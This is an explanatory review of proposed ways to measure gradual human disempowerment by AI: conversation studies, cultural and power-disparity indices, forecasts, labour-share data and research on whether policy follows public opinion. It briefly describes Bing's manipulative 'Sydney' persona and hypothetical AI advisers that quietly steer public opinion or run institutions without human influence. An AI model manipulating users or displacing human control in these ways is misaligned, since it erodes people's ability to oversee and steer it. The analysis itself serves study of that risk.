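Situational disempowerment concerns what happens to a person in a given situation rather than what they remain able to do. The researchers count a lost skill as disempowering only if people need it to see the world accurately or to judge and act according to their values. By this definition, someone who has GPS is not disempowered by forgetting how to navigate by the stars.

That is reasonable for a study of conversations, but gradual disempowerment also depends on whether people could take back a delegated decision and carry it out competently (*reversibility*). In about one conversation in 2,500, users showed severe dependence, saying, for example, that they could not get through the day without Claude. A transcript cannot show whether this was true or whether they had coped better before. The study also did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so it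 could not detect a slow decline.

To measure lost skills, an employer would need to know how well people worked before AI was introduced, and then occasionally switch it off for randomly chosen teams. Suppose a benefits office once handled 100 claims a day with 95% accuracy. With AI it handles 300 at the same accuracy, but on days without AI it handles only 40, with 85% accuracy. Ordinary performance figures would show only the improvement, even though the office would now struggle to take the work back from the AI.

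The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that institutions require regular practice without AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. It also recommends that rules on human oversight require reviewers to demonstrate that they can override the system, not just to be present. The same exercises could supply the missing data if employers recorded the results and didn't warn staff in advance.

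### What conversations leave out about institutions

Individual conversations reveal even less about institutions. According to *Who's in Charge?*, the kind of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A factory owner may have an accurate conversation with an assistant about replacing the staff, then replace them in line with the owner's own values. Nothing in the transcript would count as disempowering, although the staff would lose their jobs and their power to strike. The study also doesn't measure what happens to other people when a user acts on the advice, such as a partner who receives a break-up message scripted by the assistant.

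An institution can also be short of expertise even if none of its employees has lost a skill. The World Economic Forum gives the example of the European Union's AI Office, which has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates because they hold most of the knowledge. A planted error could test for this dependence too. An outside team could hide a known flaw in an AI model and see whether the office's staff find it without help from the company that built the model.

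## Which indicators have been proposed for whole economies, states and cultures, and what do they show?

An examiner can plant errors in a bank or a government office but not in a whole economy, so statisticians need indicators to follow human influence across a country. Indicators are observable quantities that stand in for something that can't be observed directly. Kulveit and colleagues suggested about ten in 2025. There are also proposals for two indices, a set of forecasting questions and a public dashboard, but most of this work is still being planned.

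Each proposed indicator measures AI's share of an activity, who holds resources or positions, or whether people's choices change the outcome. For a town's bus service, these could be the share of routes planned by software, the share of transport committee seats held by residents, and whether a petition makes the town more likely to run a night bus. Only the petition's effect is direct evidence of human influence, because software could plan every route just as residents asked, and a committee made up entirely of residents could have no effect on the timetable.

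### Ten indicators for the economy, culture and politics

Kulveit and colleagues list their indicators without computing any. The last column of the table gives plausible sources of data.

| Indicator | What it measures | Possible data |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | Who holds resources | National accounts |
| Wealth of AI-heavy industries compared with industries that rely on people | Who holds resources | Company accounts |
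| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | AI's share of activity | Surveys of firms |
| Spending by AI systems without supervision | AI's share of activity | Payment records |
| Widely consumed content made mainly by AI | AI's share of activity | Streaming and social media platforms |
| Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | AI's share of activity | Household surveys |
| Changes in how culture spreads as AI use grows | AI's share of activity | Platform records |
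| Role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces | AI's share of activity | Government records |
| Complexity of legislation | Whether people can understand the law | Texts of laws |
| Effectiveness of democratic mechanisms | Whether people's choices change outcomes | Opinion polls and records of policy |

Only the last of the ten indicators measures whether people's choices make a difference. It is also the hardest to compute, although studies of whether policy follows public opinion offer a starting point. Moon and Boudreaux's coalition metrics come close to measuring the same thing, because they concern who could settle a decision, but they require a list of participants and a rule for each decision.

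Even the simpler counts depend heavily on definitions. Suppose a bank's software approves 100,000 loans a year, averaging $10,000 each, and its board approves one merger worth $1 billion. AI makes 99.999% of these decisions by number and half by value, but none of the major ones if only mergers count as "major". A statistics office could choose any of these definitions, but it would have to use the same one for decades while firms reorganised their work around AI.

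The complexity of legislation could be a misleading measure of citizens' influence. A tax code that no citizen can follow may still do what voters wanted, especially if an AI assistant can explain it to them accurately. A dictator's one-line decree is easy to understand, even though citizens had no say in it.

In a follow-up post on open research projects, a member of Kulveit's team calls for a representative portfolio of indicators that also accounts for important things that are hard to measure. This is sensible, because the easiest data to collect are mostly about AI use. A portfolio built only from available data could contain 20 indicators and still measure almost nothing about whether people can change anything. The post also notes that governments may have reasons to reduce human influence, which makes them an awkward choice to collect the data.

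### The Cultural Human Influence Index

The most detailed proposal is for culture. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people notice when they lose a job or when their votes stop mattering, but may not notice a change in culture, because culture shapes what they want in the first place. Sahoo therefore proposes a composite index, a single score that combines several indicators. For each country or region, it would be

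C-HII = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

where each part runs from 0 to 1 and the weights w add up to 1. The parts are:

- *Production* is 1 minus AI's share of the time people spend on cultural works, such as songs, videos and articles, with more weight on the kinds of work a community values most.
- *Selection* is the share of decisions about what to show people that have meaningful human oversight, with more weight on channels that reach more people.
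- *Participation* is the time people spend interacting with each other, divided by the total time they spend interacting with people and AI.
- *Diversity* compares the variety of languages, styles and values in AI-made culture with the variety in local human culture, up to a maximum of 1.

The first three parts measure AI's share of activity, and the fourth measures what AI produces. None of them tests whether people could change their culture if they wanted to.

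Sahoo has not computed the index for any country. Large AI providers would have to report their contributions every quarter, and measuring participation would require population surveys and logs from people's devices. Production would also be difficult to measure, because it requires viewing figures from private platforms and a reliable way to tell which works AI made. Measuring attention is still better than counting works. If AI made 40% of new songs but people spent only 1% of their listening time on them, a count of songs would greatly exaggerate AI's role.

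The production part could also miss AI's influence on what people write. Sahoo describes "Sydney", a volatile and manipulative persona that users drew out of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. Journalists and users wrote about it, their writing became potential training data, and researchers were later able to prompt other companies' models to behave in similar ways. Sahoo treats this as a small case of AI taking over cultural evolution. But the index would count a newspaper article about Sydney as human culture, because a human wrote it.

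In the selection part, Sahoo defines oversight as meaningful when a person has the authority to overrule the algorithm and does so more often than some minimum rate. A platform could meet that standard by having its staff reverse a few recommendations at random, a problem that tests of individual reviewers also have.

The diversity score can improve because human culture becomes less varied. Sahoo measures variety by entropy in bits, the measure used earlier for uncertainty about the resident's choice of town project. Suppose human works in a country are spread evenly over 16 languages (4 bits) and AI works over four (2 bits). If language were the only dimension, the score would be 2/4, or 0.5. If 12 of the human languages then died out, the human figure would also fall to 2 bits and the score would rise to a perfect 1. Sahoo acknowledges that the baseline would need adjusting if AI reduced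 human diversity. Fixing the baseline at its pre-AI level would be a simple improvement.

In Sahoo's example, a companion platform that supports many styles of friendship and family life scores higher on both diversity and participation, but the formula justifies only the higher diversity score. Participation would rise only if the platform led people to spend a larger share of their social time with each other, and a more appealing AI companion could easily reduce that share.

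### How one score can hide a collapse

Suppose people in one country still make most of the songs and films they enjoy, and human editors still choose most of what they see, but they spend 90% of their social time with AI companions. Production, selection and diversity are each 0.9 and participation is 0.1, so the index is 0.70 with equal weights. A second country with 0.7 on all four parts has the same index.

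A *geometric mean*, which here multiplies the four parts and takes the fourth root, gives the two countries different scores. The table adds a third country, where AI makes and selects everything and people talk only to AI, but the works AI makes are very diverse.

| The four parts | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Lowest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
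| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The geometric mean exposes a collapse better, and it correctly gives the third country zero. But it is very sensitive to errors in the weakest part. If a poor survey put the first country's participation at 0.02 instead of 0.1, the geometric mean would drop from 0.52 to 0.35, while the ordinary average would drop only to 0.68. Since the weakest part may also be the hardest to measure, neither average can replace publishing all four parts.

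The weights matter as much as the method. The first country's index would be 0.82 if participation had a weight of 0.1 and the other parts 0.3 each, but 0.58 if participation had a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. Sahoo wants citizens' assemblies to set the weights, because experts could impose the values of a dominant culture. That is a reasonable way to decide what matters to a community, but scores would not be comparable between countries with different weights, and new weights could change a country's score by 0.24 without any change in its culture.

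Sahoo's own argument makes the choice of weights more troubling. If AI gradually changes what people value, an assembly may give less weight to human company just as people are losing it, which would keep the index from falling. Sahoo admits that communities might freely choose changes that lower their score and calls this a tension without a clean resolution. Publishing the index under both old and new weights would at least make such a shift visible.

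The alarms in Sahoo's proposal avoid the averaging problem, since they apply to each part separately. If any part falls by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months, the regulator must hold a review. But an annual limit protects poorly against a slow decline. With a limit of five points, a part that lost four points a year could go from 90% to 50% in a decade without triggering a review.

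A single number for all human influence would hide even more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence), but only as shorthand, and it does not specify how influence is distributed. In a society at 0.5, everybody could have some influence, or half the population could have a great deal and the other half none.

Existing composite indices can be well organised and still fall far short of measuring human influence. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) compares countries' laws, government initiatives, civil society activity and other conditions for responsible AI. It relies on public evidence and has been through an independent statistical audit, which can check that scores do not depend too much on their weights. But the index measures whether safeguards exist, not whether they work or how AI affects democracy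 and rights. A country could gain credit for a law requiring human review even if its officials approved everything the software recommended.

### The AI Power Disparity Index

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) focuses on power between groups instead of AI's share of activity. The proposed index would cover at least four groups: academia, civil society (including the general public), the technology sector and government. For each pair, it would describe one group's power over the other in six dimensions.

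Suppose a technology company offers a university department grants to study how to make AI cheaper. The *bases* of the company's power are its money and other resources, and the *means* is the offer of grants. The *scope* is the set of behaviours the company can affect, here the department's choice of research topic. If the offer raises the department's chance of working on cheaper AI from 20% to 50%, the *degree* is 30 percentage points. The last two dimensions are the cost of the offer to the company and what the department gives up by complying or refusing.

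Degree is the most promising part of the proposal because it measures whether one group's wishes change what another group does. Applied to the public's power over government, it would test for the kind of influence that people could lose. But this would require estimating how the government would have acted without public pressure. Kim and colleagues do not make such an estimate for any pair of groups, and one of their example indicators, the number of press releases a group issues, measures the group's effort rather than its effect on others.

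Their informal assessment of current trends also relies on resources. They conclude that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups because hardware has become cheaper, private investment has grown and capable models are widely available. That conclusion is plausible, but only the growth in private investment clearly favours technology companies, since cheaper hardware and widely available models could also help universities and the public.

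A larger limitation for detecting gradual disempowerment is that the index's definition of power covers only relations between human actors. If AI systems ran a technology company, the index would count their power as the technology sector's. If they also ran the ministry that regulates the company, the index could show a healthy balance between industry and government even though people played no part in it. Adding a group for AI systems that act without close human direction would fix this in principle, but analysts would have to decide when a company's software belongs in that group and when it is still the company's tool.

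The index is still a concept. A standard handbook for building indices lists ten steps, and Kim and colleagues have worked on the first, setting out the theory. For the rest they recommend the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers after each round. Anonymity is especially useful here because employees of large AI companies might otherwise dominate a discussion about their own power.

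Kim and colleagues reject a single score for a group's total power because its money and its legal authority may not be comparable. They would instead publish a profile of each group, separate scores for each relationship and a written report. They don't want to eliminate every disparity, because a government should have more power than a company to pass laws. They hope policymakers will use the index as US competition authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration. However, an authority can calculate market concentration from each firm's share of sales, and there is no similar record of how often one group changes another's behaviour.

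### Forecasts and a dashboard

When 80,000 Hours asked David Duvenaud about a "Gradual Disempowerment Index", he described an effort, run mainly by other people, to write specific questions about the future for experts and skilled forecasters to answer. People who doubt that humans will lose control now have to write a paper or appear on a podcast to explain why. With good questions, they could express their disagreement as probabilities.

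Writing the questions has proved difficult. Duvenaud once suggested tracking the rate of sexually transmitted diseases, because a steep fall could mean that people had retreated into virtual reality and stopped meeting in person, but it could also mean a breakthrough in public health. Duvenaud described the general problem as "good empowerment looks a lot like bad disempowerment". The most relevant questions would be about whether a group wanted something and could not get it, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what a large group wants.

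The answer to a question about people's share of income can depend on who counts as human. Suppose forecasters are asked whether people will receive more than 10% of national income. Years later, biological humans receive 8%, and digital copies of people receive another 12%. The answer is yes only if the copies count as human. Duvenaud expects AI–human hybrids to fight for the right to be defined as human, with a large share of income at stake. Forecasters could be asked a separate question for each definition, which would work as long as biological and digital humans remain easy to tell apart.

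In July 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus listed three indexes, each built from a group of questions, on the spread of AI through society (21 questions), readiness for highly capable AI in 2030 (8 questions) and threats to US democracy (40 questions). None was about gradual disempowerment. Metaculus has also asked *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* By January 2025, 16 people had answered, with a combined estimate of about 8%, but that is too few people and too long ago to be much use now.

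Even a well-designed set of forecasts would measure only expectations. If a new AI model persuaded forecasters that people would lose control by 2040, the index would rise overnight, although nobody had yet lost any influence. Forecasts could therefore be valuable as an early warning, but only if other indicators later showed whether they were right. Duvenaud compares people to a turkey that takes its daily feeding as evidence that the farmer cares about it, until the day it is slaughtered. Forecasters would make the same mistake if they relied on how well people are treated now.

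The website *Tracking AI Influence* has the simpler aim of showing key indicators of AI's growing role in the economy, culture and society alongside recent news. A dashboard like this can make scattered figures easy to find, and keeping the indicators separate avoids the problem of how to weight them. But it tracks AI's influence rather than people's, and the two could rise together, for example if AI helped people organise a successful campaign against a new law.

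### Labour's share of income

Some of the underlying statistics exist, and labour's share of income has by far the longest record. US workers received 52.8% of output in pay and benefits in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026), which summarises a Fortune article. The share had averaged about 55.6% so far this decade.

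Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. The Commerce Department, which produces this figure, calculates the share differently, so the figure can't be joined to the other series to show a drop of three percentage points over the summer. Both series show a decline, though, and 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which the Commerce Department's figure is below half.

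Much of the decline happened before generative AI. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports a fall from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) traces the decline to 1960 and attributes it first to globalisation and automation, and later to "superstar" firms, which earn a lot with relatively few employees. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) adds the weakening of trade unions as a cause.

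These causes have different implications for human influence. If a factory moves abroad, its work goes to other people, so the US share can fall without any loss to people as a whole. Weaker unions mean that workers have lost influence, but mostly to employers, who are also human. Automation fits the argument about gradual disempowerment best, though the income from machines still goes to their owners. Labour's share counts only pay, so it leaves out the dividends and pensions that people receive from companies. It would therefore be a much better indicator of people's bargaining power as workers than of all the income they control.

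A falling labour share does not have to mean lower wages either. *Resolving the automation paradox* estimates that more automation would reduce labour's share in the United States but raise average pay, because each worker would produce more. It also predicts greater inequality, because a small part of the population owns most capital. However, inflation-adjusted hourly pay fell by 0.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). One year is too short to refute the estimate, but the fall in pay makes this benign explanation less convincing for the latest decline in labour's share.

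*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* looks for a more direct sign that output is ceasing to reach people, which it calls "Ghost GDP". It compares growth in output with growth in personal income, after inflation, and finds a gap that has widened since 2020. But the US government sent households large emergency payments in 2020 and 2021 and then stopped, which would slow the growth of personal income in the following years even if AI had no effect.

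The same paper points to a fall in the number of times a year that people spend each dollar in circulation, from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025. It argues that one would expect this fall if income moved from workers, who spend most of it, to owners of capital, who save more. But the figure also falls when the supply of money grows faster than spending, as it did in 2020. Neither series is good evidence of lost influence without a way to remove these effects.

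### Employment

US employers created 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, and only 29,000 in September 2026, according to UA.News. Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that AI could displace 6–7% of jobs as it spreads through the economy, though it would also create new ones.

Immigration policy is a rival explanation, because employers cannot fill as many jobs if fewer people are available. The National Foundation for American Policy, a research organisation, estimates that the number of foreign-born workers in the United States has fallen by 1.1 to 1.4 million since January 2025. Unemployment should rise clearly if AI is replacing people who still want to work, but much less if the workforce is shrinking. The rate had risen to 4.2% in September but was still fairly low, which suggests that AI is not the only cause. This does not rule AI out, because people who give up looking for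 work no longer count as unemployed.

Even accurate job figures would cover only part of people's influence at work. An official who approves whatever the software recommends counts as one job, the same as an official who makes the decisions.

### AI use at work and at home

Data on how much people use AI are getting better, partly because researchers have begun to ask the same questions repeatedly. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a recurring survey of experts, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, which implies a starting point of 4–5%. The forecast predates the rapid advances of 2026, so it may be too low.

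More assistance could easily mean more influence, as it did for the florist. An hour of checking spelling also counts the same as an hour of sending out whatever the software drafted. Hours of use would be more informative if surveys also recorded who set the task, who checked the result and whether the worker could have rejected it.

Records of conversations can provide some of that detail. *Who's in Charge?* describes ready-made scripts that some people apparently used word for word, which is a much clearer case of delegation than an hour of AI assistance. But the rising trend in that study may partly reflect users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems. The study also covers only one company's assistant, while ChatGPT alone had more than 800 million weekly users in 2025.

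The expert panel also forecast the use of AI for companionship, one of the cultural indicators that Kulveit and colleagues suggest. The median expert expected 15% of US adults to use AI for companionship daily by 2030, about two and a half times the share at the time of the forecast, which implies a starting share of roughly 6%.

Whether this growth is a loss depends on what the time with AI replaces. Suppose a widower talks to a neighbour for half an hour a day, then starts talking to an AI companion for half an hour as well. His score on the participation part of Sahoo's index falls from 1 to 0.5, although he sees his neighbour as much as before. If he then gave up the AI and halved his time with the neighbour, his score would return to 1. A survey that also measured hours of human contact would show that his contact was unchanged in the first case and halved in the second.

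## Can the public's ability to steer a society be estimated from data?

A government can do what the public wants for reasons unrelated to public opinion. Suppose 70% of a country's people want its museums to stay free, and the government keeps them free. Ministers might have done this anyway because tourists like free museums. To find out whether the public had any power over the decision, an analyst would need to know what ministers would have done if 70% had wanted an entry charge, but there is no record of that because it never happened.

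Any measure of human influence depends on what would happen if people chose differently, but the available data cover only what they did choose and what followed. An analyst can at best estimate the missing outcome, for example by comparing decisions that were alike except in what the public wanted.

### Estimating what never happened

The formal measures of one person's power require a world model, and social scientists have no agreed one for a society. Two analysts could therefore disagree about how much power a vote to double the tax on AI companies gives the public. One expects the companies to pay, so she concludes that the voters control a great deal of money. The other expects the companies to move abroad within a year, so he concludes that the voters control almost nothing. If no country has tried such a tax, past data cannot settle the disagreement. The analysts may also disagree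 about how people would react. Jedlička expects reactance, people's tendency to resist when they feel their freedom is threatened. A model that included reactance would usually give a higher estimate of the public's power than one that did not, even if both used the same data.

Estimates of the public's control also depend on how far ahead they look. A ministry could follow every annual vote on its budget and still sign contracts that leave it unable to operate without one company's AI by 2040. An estimate looking one year ahead would show voters in full control of the ministry, while one looking 15 years ahead might show them with very little control. The longer estimate would rely on an uncertain forecast.

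The estimate depends just as much on how finely the analyst divides the outcomes. If the only possible outcomes are "taxes rise" and "taxes fall", choosing between them takes one bit of information, and an election between two parties can supply it. If there are 1,000 possible tax codes, choosing one takes about ten bits. The election still supplies at most one of them, and officials, lobbyists or software determine the rest.

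Studies of representation have a similar problem. Some compare citizens with politicians one issue at a time, and others give each person a single score from left to right. Broockman argues in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (2015) that the single score mostly measures how consistently a person takes one side. A citizen with strongly left-wing views on half of the issues and strongly right-wing views on the rest scores in the middle and looks like a moderate. Legislators seem more extreme on such scores than the people they represent, but Broockman finds that this difference disappears when the two groups are compared properly.

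Some choices have an effect only if many people make them together. Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall (2018), in *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement*, cite a 1983 poll in which 40% of US residents thought there might be a nuclear war by 1998. Only a very small minority joined any collective protest. An analyst could estimate the public's power as anything from none, by considering a single marcher, to enormous, by assuming that all 40% had marched. A useful estimate requires knowing how many people would realistically have joined, which can't be determined from the poll or the count of protesters.

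The most troubling obstacle is that AI may shape what people want. Suppose most of a country uses an AI assistant that mentions the benefits of toll roads slightly more often than the costs. Support for toll roads rises from 40% to 60% in two years, and the government, which takes advice from the same system, builds them. Policy now matches public opinion, but the influence ran from the software to the public. The order of events would not reveal this, because opinion changed before policy did. A better test would compare the assistant's users with similar people who never used it, or randomly assign people assistants with different leanings.

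People can change their opinions without losing influence. Someone who learns from accurate figures that toll roads reduce congestion is not necessarily disempowered in the sense that *Who's in Charge?* uses. An analyst would therefore have to judge how an AI assistant persuaded people as well as how many it persuaded.

### Does policy follow public opinion?

The nearest existing method is the study of *responsiveness*, which is how much an institution's decisions change when the preferences of the people it serves change. In the best-known example, *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) examined 1,779 cases between 1981 and 2002 in which a national survey asked Americans whether they favoured a specific policy change. For each case, they estimated support among middle-income people and among people at the 90th income percentile, whom they call affluent. They also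 recorded which powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change, and whether it happened within four years.

In the table, a higher number means that policy followed the group more closely.

| Whose preferences | Each group considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

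Each group seems to have influence when considered alone. But among proposals with the same support from the affluent and from interest groups, average citizens' support has almost no link to policy. In the model, a proposal has about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens want it. When support among the affluent rises from one in five to four in five, the chance rises from 18% to 45%.

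Ordinary people still got much of what they wanted, because the affluent often wanted the same things. They were less successful when they wanted change, since the American system favours leaving things as they are. Proposals with 80% public support succeeded only 43% of the time.

Gilens and Page acknowledge some limits to their study. Their affluent group had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012, so its members were well off but not a ruling class. All their variables together explain only about 7% of the variation in policy outcomes. They also say less about the power to shape what the public wants, though they suspect it may help explain why rich and average citizens agree so often.

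### The problem of overlapping preferences

That agreement is also the study's main weakness, because when two groups want nearly the same things, it is hard to tell which one the government is following. The correlation between the preferences of average and affluent citizens was 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after a correction for survey error, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together.

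Bashir (2015) tested the method on artificial data in which average citizens had a known amount of influence. When their true influence was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the estimate was still practically zero in over 20% of trials. A result of 0.03 is therefore weak evidence that average citizens had no influence.

Bashir also looked at the 185 cases in which the two groups were on opposite sides. Average citizens got their way in 47% of them, which gives little sign of domination by the rich. The figure is consistent with equal influence, but also with no influence by either group, because a government that tossed a coin would satisfy each side about half the time.

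The political scientist Peter Enns raised a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). He found that even when the middle class and the affluent differ in their support for a policy, the outcome is roughly what it would be if politicians listened to the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015) that people can get the policies they want without having influenced them. In *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015), Enns answered that the practical stakes were small. Gilens had found that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle class to get policies they strongly favoured, but that finding came from 5.1% of the data. Giving the middle class the same success rate on those proposals would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

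When it comes to gradual disempowerment, Gilens has the better argument. A public that gets what it wants by coincidence is safe only while decision-makers want the same things. If AI changes what decision-makers need, their wishes could diverge from the public's, and the public would have no way to make them comply.

Enns returned to the subject in May 2026 with a stronger criticism of the evidence, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Much of Gilens's earlier work concentrated on disagreements by using only proposals on which support among richer and poorer people differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026) shows that this restriction can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two sets of data disappears in the combined data.

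The invented figures below illustrate this with the share of proposals that become law. The middle row includes equal numbers of proposals from both sets.

| Support among poorer people | Richer people keener | Poorer people keener | Both sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | none | 35% |
| 50% | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| 70% | none | 35% | 35% |

Within each set, 20 points more support among poorer people raises the success rate by ten points. In the combined column, their support appears to make no difference, because proposals that richer people like more tend to pass more often and to have less support among poorer people.

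Enns then simulated 1,000 data sets in which people at the 10th and 90th income percentiles had equal influence. On these data, Gilens's method gave typical estimates of −0.01 for the poorer group and 0.49 for the richer one, almost the same as the 0.02 and 0.46 Gilens found in the real data. The method would also imply that women, Democrats and independents had no influence on US policy for two decades, which is hard to believe.

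This does not show that policy follows the poor. Enns concludes that the data cannot show which income group policy responds to. After correcting the method, Enns ran simulations in which only one group had any influence, and the results attributed influence to both. Proposals that richer people like more also pass more often. The reason is unclear, but it could be their influence. The 2014 model, which used all 1,779 cases, does not solve the problem because its results depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of survey error.

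The data are more informative about the public as a whole, whose preferences overlap very little with those of interest groups. Enns finds that policy matches the public's preferences about as closely as it matches those of interest groups. This is encouraging, and the public as a whole is the group that matters most for gradual disempowerment. But the finding is a correlation. After a terrorist attack, for instance, voters and ministers may both want tighter security without either following the other.

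An AI adviser trained on human writing will probably recommend much of what people already favour, which would also make it hard to tell from the record of decisions whether ministers are following the public or the adviser. If the correlation between the public's preferences and the adviser's recommendations were 0.94, separating their influence would take nearly nine times as many decisions as it would with no correlation. The difference would become obvious only once the adviser and the public disagreed often, and by then it might be too late.

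### What a yearly figure would need

Monitoring gradual disempowerment would require repeating such a study every year, but Gilens and Page's 1,779 cases cover 22 years, or about 81 a year. With all the cases, their estimate for average citizens has a margin of error of about ±0.16. With only 81, the margin would be about ±0.7, nearly as large as the estimated effect of the affluent.

Even combining many years of data may not reveal a decline in the public's influence. Suppose the simple link between average citizens and policy halved over 20 years, from 0.64 to 0.32. A standard test would detect the decline only about one time in five with 81 cases a year, and about four times in five with 500. Gilens's assistants spent many hours searching news reports and official records to find out what had happened to each proposal, so collecting 500 cases a year would once have been extremely laborious.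 AI could now do much of the searching, with people checking a random sample.

The results would also arrive late. With a four-year window, the figure for 2026 would not be final until 2030. Gilens and Page found that most changes happened within two years, so an office could publish a provisional figure in 2028.

The choice of questions is harder to get right. Pollsters ask about subjects in the news, so the figure could change when the news does, even if the public's influence stays the same. The office would need a fixed way of choosing proposals, including some that people want but no politician has taken up. It would also need to record what AI systems recommended before each decision and make sure its survey respondents were people. All of this would cover only government. A similar study of companies would have to measure whether their decisions follow the wishes of customers and staff.

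### Natural experiments and simulated societies

Because correlations are hard to interpret, Enns recommends other methods, including field experiments and audit studies. In an audit study, researchers send officials requests that are identical except for one detail, such as whether the writer is a business owner or an employee, and compare the replies. This gives good evidence about who gets an answer, but little evidence about who can get a law changed.

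Referendums offer a more direct test because they record what people want on the exact proposal. Enns cites a study that compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of rich and poor neighbourhoods voted on the same proposals. It found no sign that people with lower incomes were less well represented.

Very close referendums are especially useful for this estimate because chance largely decides which side wins. Suppose 200 towns vote on whether to limit traffic in the centre, and the measure narrowly passes in 100 and narrowly fails in the rest. Three years later, traffic has fallen in 80 of the towns that passed it and in 30 of those that didn't. Passing the measure therefore led to less traffic in about 50 more towns out of 100. If researchers repeated the comparison every decade and the difference shrank from 50 to 20, that would be strong evidence that votes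 were having less effect. They would have to measure the traffic itself, because a town could pass the limit without its traffic software applying it.

Such experiments cover only decisions that are put to a vote. The effect of a town's vote may also be a poor guide to a nation's power over its largest companies.

Researchers could test counterfactuals in a simulated society by running it once with voters who want free museums and again with voters who want a charge, and comparing the results. The results would describe only the simulation, though. Whether the public turned out to be powerful would depend, for example, on whether the designers assumed that politicians fear losing elections.

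Simulations are much better for testing the measures themselves, which is how Bashir and Enns used them. A statistics office could create artificial data in which the public's influence halves over 20 years, apply its proposed index, and see how often the index declines. It could repeat the test with simulated AI advisers that agree with the public 90% of the time. An index that failed these tests would be unlikely to work on a real country's messier data.

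### Asking people how much control they have

For decades, development researchers have tried the more direct approach of asking people about their own lives. Interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover many countries, ask married women who usually has the final say on matters such as household purchases and visits to family. Other surveys measure *self-efficacy*, a person's confidence that they can do something.

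The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, which researchers have used in Bangladesh, Ghana and Nepal, includes a measure of motivation called the Relative Autonomy Index. A woman might say whether she works inside or outside the home, then how far she agrees with reasons such as wanting to do the work, finding it personally important, fearing trouble, or fearing that others will think badly of her. Her score rises the more her own reasons outweigh outside pressure.

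*Measuring Empowerment in Practice* (Alsop and Heinsohn, 2005), a World Bank paper, distinguishes between having a choice, using it and getting the chosen result. This distinction would transfer well to AI. If software rejects 1,000 people's benefit claims, all of them may have the right to ask for a human review, but perhaps only 100 ask for one and only five get the decision changed. A survey that measured only whether people had the right would count all 1,000 as empowered.

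Researchers check these measures in several ways, such as testing whether answers to related questions rise and fall together and whether people's confidence in doing something predicts what they then do. The Multidimensional Poverty Peer Network (MPPN) compared common measures by how well researchers had validated them, how many questions they needed and whether they made sense everywhere. It favoured questions about decision-making, self-efficacy, the Relative Autonomy Index and attitudes to partner violence, but called for more testing among people over 50. Only 6 of the 42 poverty indices it reviewed included anything related to agency, so such measures are not routine even in this well-developed field.

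Consistent answers can still mislead. When a woman says she works because she wants people to like her, her answer is meant to indicate internal pressure. But Gram and colleagues point out that where a person's survival depends on being liked, the same answer may describe a real outside threat.

Their larger criticism is that no score is free of value judgements. They describe a woman with medical training who gives up her career because her husband forbids her to work, but is content because she genuinely wants to please him. A measure of opportunity gives her the lowest score for employment, while a measure of motivation could give her a high one. Averaging the two would make her "half empowered", which fits neither view. Someone who thinks people need the chance to try different lives will say that she has lost something essential, and more data will not change that judgement.

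The same disagreement would arise over AI. A retired teacher who happily leaves every financial decision to an AI system would score high on the Relative Autonomy Index but could score low on a question about who makes the decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that meaningful agency does not require people to supervise every action, but that anyone assessing it must still judge which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Gram and colleagues recommend choosing one main measure, stating the values behind it, and checking whether other measures change the conclusion. This is better than averaging the measures, which would hide the disagreement.

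These surveys also measure little of people's collective power. MPPN describes group membership, voting and volunteering as signs of collective agency, but considers the usual questions about groups too long for a poverty survey. Gram and colleagues knew of no study in a poorer country that had measured women's collective empowerment, as opposed to each woman's own part in it. In one of their examples, a policy that reserves 1% of civil service jobs for local women gives every woman a chance of a job but barely changes what women can achieve as a group. A national survey could therefore find that most people feel in control of their homes and work even if the public had lost control of the state.

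### How much influence did people have before AI?

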